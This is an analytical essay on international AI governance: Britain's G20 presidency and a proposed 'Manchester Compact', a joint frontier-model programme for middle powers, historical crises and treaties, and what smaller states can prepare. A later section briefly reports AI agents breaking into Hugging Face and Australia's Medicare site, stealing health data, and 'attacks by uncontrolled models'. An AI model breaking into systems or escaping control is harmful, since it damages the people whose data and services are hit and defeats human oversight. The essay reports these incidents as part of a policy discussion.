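The G20 has long used cooperative language about AI. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) reports an analysis of 71 official documents from 2016 to 2024 that found no language of race or rivalry in their discussion of how to govern AI. Turobov thinks this shows that cooperation can survive great-power competition. But the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China during the same period, so the language may have stayed cooperative because the documents didn't affect the rivalry.

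### Britain's bid to broker a compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in December 2026. Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, promised the UN in September that he would use the presidency to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", as NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* reported. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that he wanted G20 leaders to agree on a "Manchester Compact" when they meet in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027.

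IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* sets out Burnham's four principles. People should be able to spot problems in AI systems and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents, and independent experts should assess how well they manage those risks. AI should also benefit the public, for instance through science and medicine.

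None of these principles limits the pace of development, even though the pace alarmed Burnham's own experts. He cited a letter in which AISI said that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though the institute remained "highly uncertain". According to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, seeks G20 accord*, AISI also wrote that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. If so, companies could follow all four principles and still build something they can't control.

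Burnham says Britain can act as an "honest broker" because of its expertise and its ties with the United States, the EU and China (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). The claim to expertise is strong, but Beijing has reasons to doubt Britain's neutrality. Burnham announced an AI defence partnership with the Pentagon on the day of his UN speech, and in November Britain signed the American-led declaration on AI supply chains. Chatham House notes in *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) that the frontier models and most of the computing power are still in the United States.

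Britain has also been careful about what it signs. That same week in September, Finland and Norway presented a declaration calling for human control of frontier AI and a global system of oversight. Mitk reports that 22 countries backed it, including Australia, but not the United States or Britain. A person familiar with the British government's thinking said the government feared that signing formal agreements at this stage could alienate the White House. With that fear, Britain will struggle as a broker to bring Beijing a proposal that Washington dislikes.

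One alternative is for some states to begin without the others. enikos.gr, summarizing a Politico report from early December, quotes a senior figure who wants something close to a "coalition of the willing". The term recalls the countries supporting Ukraine, which have worked for almost two years on a plan for its postwar security but have yet to put it into practice. Like other small groups, such a coalition could adopt common tests but not a rule on the pace of AI development.

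### The comparison with Gordon Brown

Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports that Burnham recalled in his UN speech how the G20 formed small working groups during the 2008 financial crisis, which set principles for each country to apply. At Brown's London summit in April 2009, leaders promised $1.1 trillion to support the world economy, much of it through the IMF, and created the Financial Stability Board to watch for new dangers.

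Brown had advantages that Burnham lacks. All the large economies were in trouble at once, and their finance ministries and central banks already knew how to work together. President Bush had called the first crisis summit in Washington in November 2008, and the Federal Reserve's loans to foreign central banks had peaked at more than $500 billion. Brown was therefore brokering a deal that the United States wanted and was helping to pay for, so 2009 is a poor example of cooperation without a leading state.

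Time is also short. Burnham told the committee that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards. But enikos.gr reports that the Miami summit in December will probably have no separate session on technology. It also reports that Jonathan Black, who negotiated at the G20 for earlier prime ministers, expects detailed talks only in 2027. Burnham and his staff were still working on the four principles the weekend before the hearing. Tim Clement-Jones, who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said the principles needed a lot of work. An MP from Burnham's own party complained that neither Beijing nor Washington had any idea what Britain wanted.

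Some British officials want countries to agree first on technical standards that AI companies could largely police themselves, and then to attempt a formal agreement on regulation, which the United States, China or both would probably resist. The first step is realistic. AISI plans to publish proposed standards before the Miami summit, although Andrew Strait, who worked there until August, thinks fully developed standards would take years.

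### A joint frontier programme

Middle powers might have more influence if they built frontier models themselves. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford memo, proposes that "bridge powers" do this together. The term refers to countries that have substantial AI skills and resources but are too small to stay at the frontier alone.

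They compare this with three other choices. A country can buy access to closed foreign models, but the supplier can cut it off. It can use open models, but these are less advanced, and governments may stop companies from releasing the most capable ones. It can support its own national companies, but each country would then pay separately for the same infrastructure. The risk of losing access to closed models became obvious in June 2026, when a US government order cut foreign users off from Anthropic's newest models. Manthorpe, in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*, describes "a major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States.

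The argument that bridge powers can afford a joint programme depends on sharing fixed costs. Training a model costs the same however many countries use it, so ten countries can split the bill. In their memo, Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the computing cluster used for it will cost $20.6 billion. The EU alone has committed more than €20 billion to AI computing, including five centres with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. Abecassis and colleagues also count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China.

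A frontier programme would cost more than these figures for a single model, because it needs many training runs and each generation costs more than the last. At the memo's growth rate of 2.4-fold a year, the leading run would cost about $38 billion in 2030. The other G7 countries had computing power equal to about 79,000 H100s in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. The 87 researchers include people who already work for American companies, and nobody knows how many would move. Most of the chips would also be American, so the US government could delay the programme by withholding export licences.

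Abecassis and colleagues argue that the programme would give its members more influence in negotiations even if it never took the lead, because the United States and China could no longer set the rules alone. Members could, for example, offer to stop their own project if both leading powers stopped theirs. Some members already have leverage, such as the Netherlands, which can withhold ASML's chip-making machines whether or not it helps to build a model.

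The obvious objection is that the programme would add another racer. In an earlier example, two racers, each with an independent 30% chance of causing a disaster, brought the risk to 51%. A third racer with the same chance would raise it to 66%, and a more careful one with a 10% chance would raise it to 56%. The programme could offset this added risk if it sometimes led to an agreement under which all three stopped and the risk disappeared. It would have to do so at least 22% of the time if it were as careless as the others, or 9% if it were careful.

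A programme that stayed well behind the frontier would add less danger, but the leading powers would have little reason to bargain over it. The memo comes closest to answering the objection when it argues that careful development would attract scarce researchers, so other developers would have to become more careful to keep theirs. Anthropic's founders had a similar hope, and the company's chief executive is now asking governments to help slow the race.

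### Whether agreement needs a crisis

In a March 2026 paper for the London research institute Chatham House, Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better summits or clearer principles will produce binding rules. The leading powers put national advantage first, and other countries want access to AI more than they want to regulate it. Companies also have far more money and information than the officials who oversee them. In 2023 Britain gave its AI institute £100 million for two years, which they say is less than major laboratories spend in a week.

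Some expect rapid progress only when the harm from inaction becomes too serious to ignore, probably after a crisis such as an AI failure that freezes financial markets. A crisis speeds up decisions and weakens those who would normally block them. Whether it leads to lasting rules depends on how leaders explain the event, who has recognized authority to respond, whether channels for cooperation already exist, and whether the main players' interests align.

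Their three main cases are the financial crisis, the WannaCry attack and Covid-19, and they discuss Chernobyl more briefly. Adding two older crises gives a broader test.

| Crisis | International response | Limits on the leading powers |
|---|---|---|
| **Great Depression** | The London conference of 1933 failed | None |
| **Cuban missile crisis, 1962** | A hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests within a year | No more tests in the air, in space or under water |
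| **Chernobyl, 1986** | Treaties on warning and assistance within five months, and one on reactor safety in 1994 | None on nuclear weapons |
| **Financial crisis, 2007–08** | The Financial Stability Board and Basel III | Higher capital requirements for their banks |
| **WannaCry, 2017** | No new treaty | None |
| **Covid-19** | A pandemic agreement in 2025, without the US | None on the US |

The amount of harm a crisis causes doesn't predict whether governments will reach agreement. Covid-19 killed an estimated 19 to 36 million people, yet governments mostly responded separately. Members of the World Health Organization took five years to adopt an agreement, and left the rules on sharing pathogens and vaccines for later talks. The financial crisis killed few people directly, but it hit all the major economies at once, and officials broadly understood how it was spreading.

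WannaCry, a program that locked files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain then centralized its response to cyberattacks, but no international body had the authority to do the same. UN experts had already agreed in 2015 on a rule against attacking critical infrastructure. Wilkinson and colleagues credit WannaCry with clarifying that states should not target hospitals and other vital services, but it can at most have strengthened the existing rule.

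Rivals have also reached agreements without a disaster first. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1959 to keep military bases out of Antarctica and in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. Neither badly wanted what it gave up, which is harder to say of frontier AI. Wilkinson and colleagues are right that a crisis can help, but it isn't sufficient, and the record doesn't show that it is necessary.

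They advise governments to prepare in several ways:

- Write treaty texts in advance, including "red lines" that define unacceptable risks.
- Give AI institutes formal powers in a crisis, with agreed events that trigger them.
- Develop ways to shut down or repair dangerous models quickly.
- Set up private channels between governments and between experts.
- Get companies to share more information about capabilities and failures.
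- Plan how to explain a crisis without causing panic or blaming the wrong party.

Most of this preparation would be useful even without a crisis. States that prepare are also more likely to influence the rules, whereas poorer countries had little say in those that followed the 2008 financial crisis. But waiting for a crisis is a poor strategy. An event terrible enough to change minds in both Washington and Beijing might be the disaster that a pace rule was supposed to prevent. If each government blamed the other for it, the result could be a faster race or a war.

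### What the incidents of 2026 changed

The AI incidents of 2026 have changed some policies, but none has led to a limit on the pace of development. The G20 ministers accepted principles that favour faster adoption about seven weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to InfoCom, the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen cited recent attacks by uncontrolled models at that meeting and called for close coordination. The EU still endorsed the principles. InfoCom also reports that the US government now examines the most powerful models before release, but on a voluntary basis.

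Governments reacted more strongly when their own systems were affected. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the UN in September that OpenAI's agents had broken into his country's Medicare website and stolen health data, and Australia backed the declaration by Finland and Norway. In late November a cyberattack forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline. IBTimes UK reports that Burnham's government is treating the attack as AI-enabled, though investigators have not established who was responsible. Burnham announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. A source quoted by enikos.gr said the attack convinced him that matters had become serious.

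The incident channel between the United States and China is the clearest international change, but the two governments had been planning AI talks since May, before the July breach. The breach may have influenced what they agreed without being the reason they met. Attacks can also strengthen the case for racing, as Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen showed.

These incidents don't refute Chatham House's argument, because their damage was far smaller than that of the financial crisis and fell unevenly. But they suggest that moderate harm leads first to better defences, reporting and warnings, which governments can adopt without giving up any capability.

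### What smaller states can prepare

Smaller states have helped rivals prepare for an agreement before. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, an international disarmament conference formed a group of scientists to study how earthquake sensors could detect nuclear tests. Experts from both Cold War blocs took part and later ran trials of a worldwide network. When governments negotiated the test ban treaty in the 1990s, much of the work on detection was already done.

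Middle powers could do similar work for AI. Their institutes can develop tests, and their officials can draft definitions and treaty clauses that neither rival would accept from the other. The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report can supply shared facts. Washington and Beijing might also admit inspectors from a third country more readily than each other's. Middle powers are less useful as messengers, since Trump and Xi already meet often.

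None of this lets smaller states force either leading country to slow down. They can refuse to buy its models, but that would barely affect its companies' research. Similarly, the detection work for the test ban treaty didn't persuade either leading country to ratify it.
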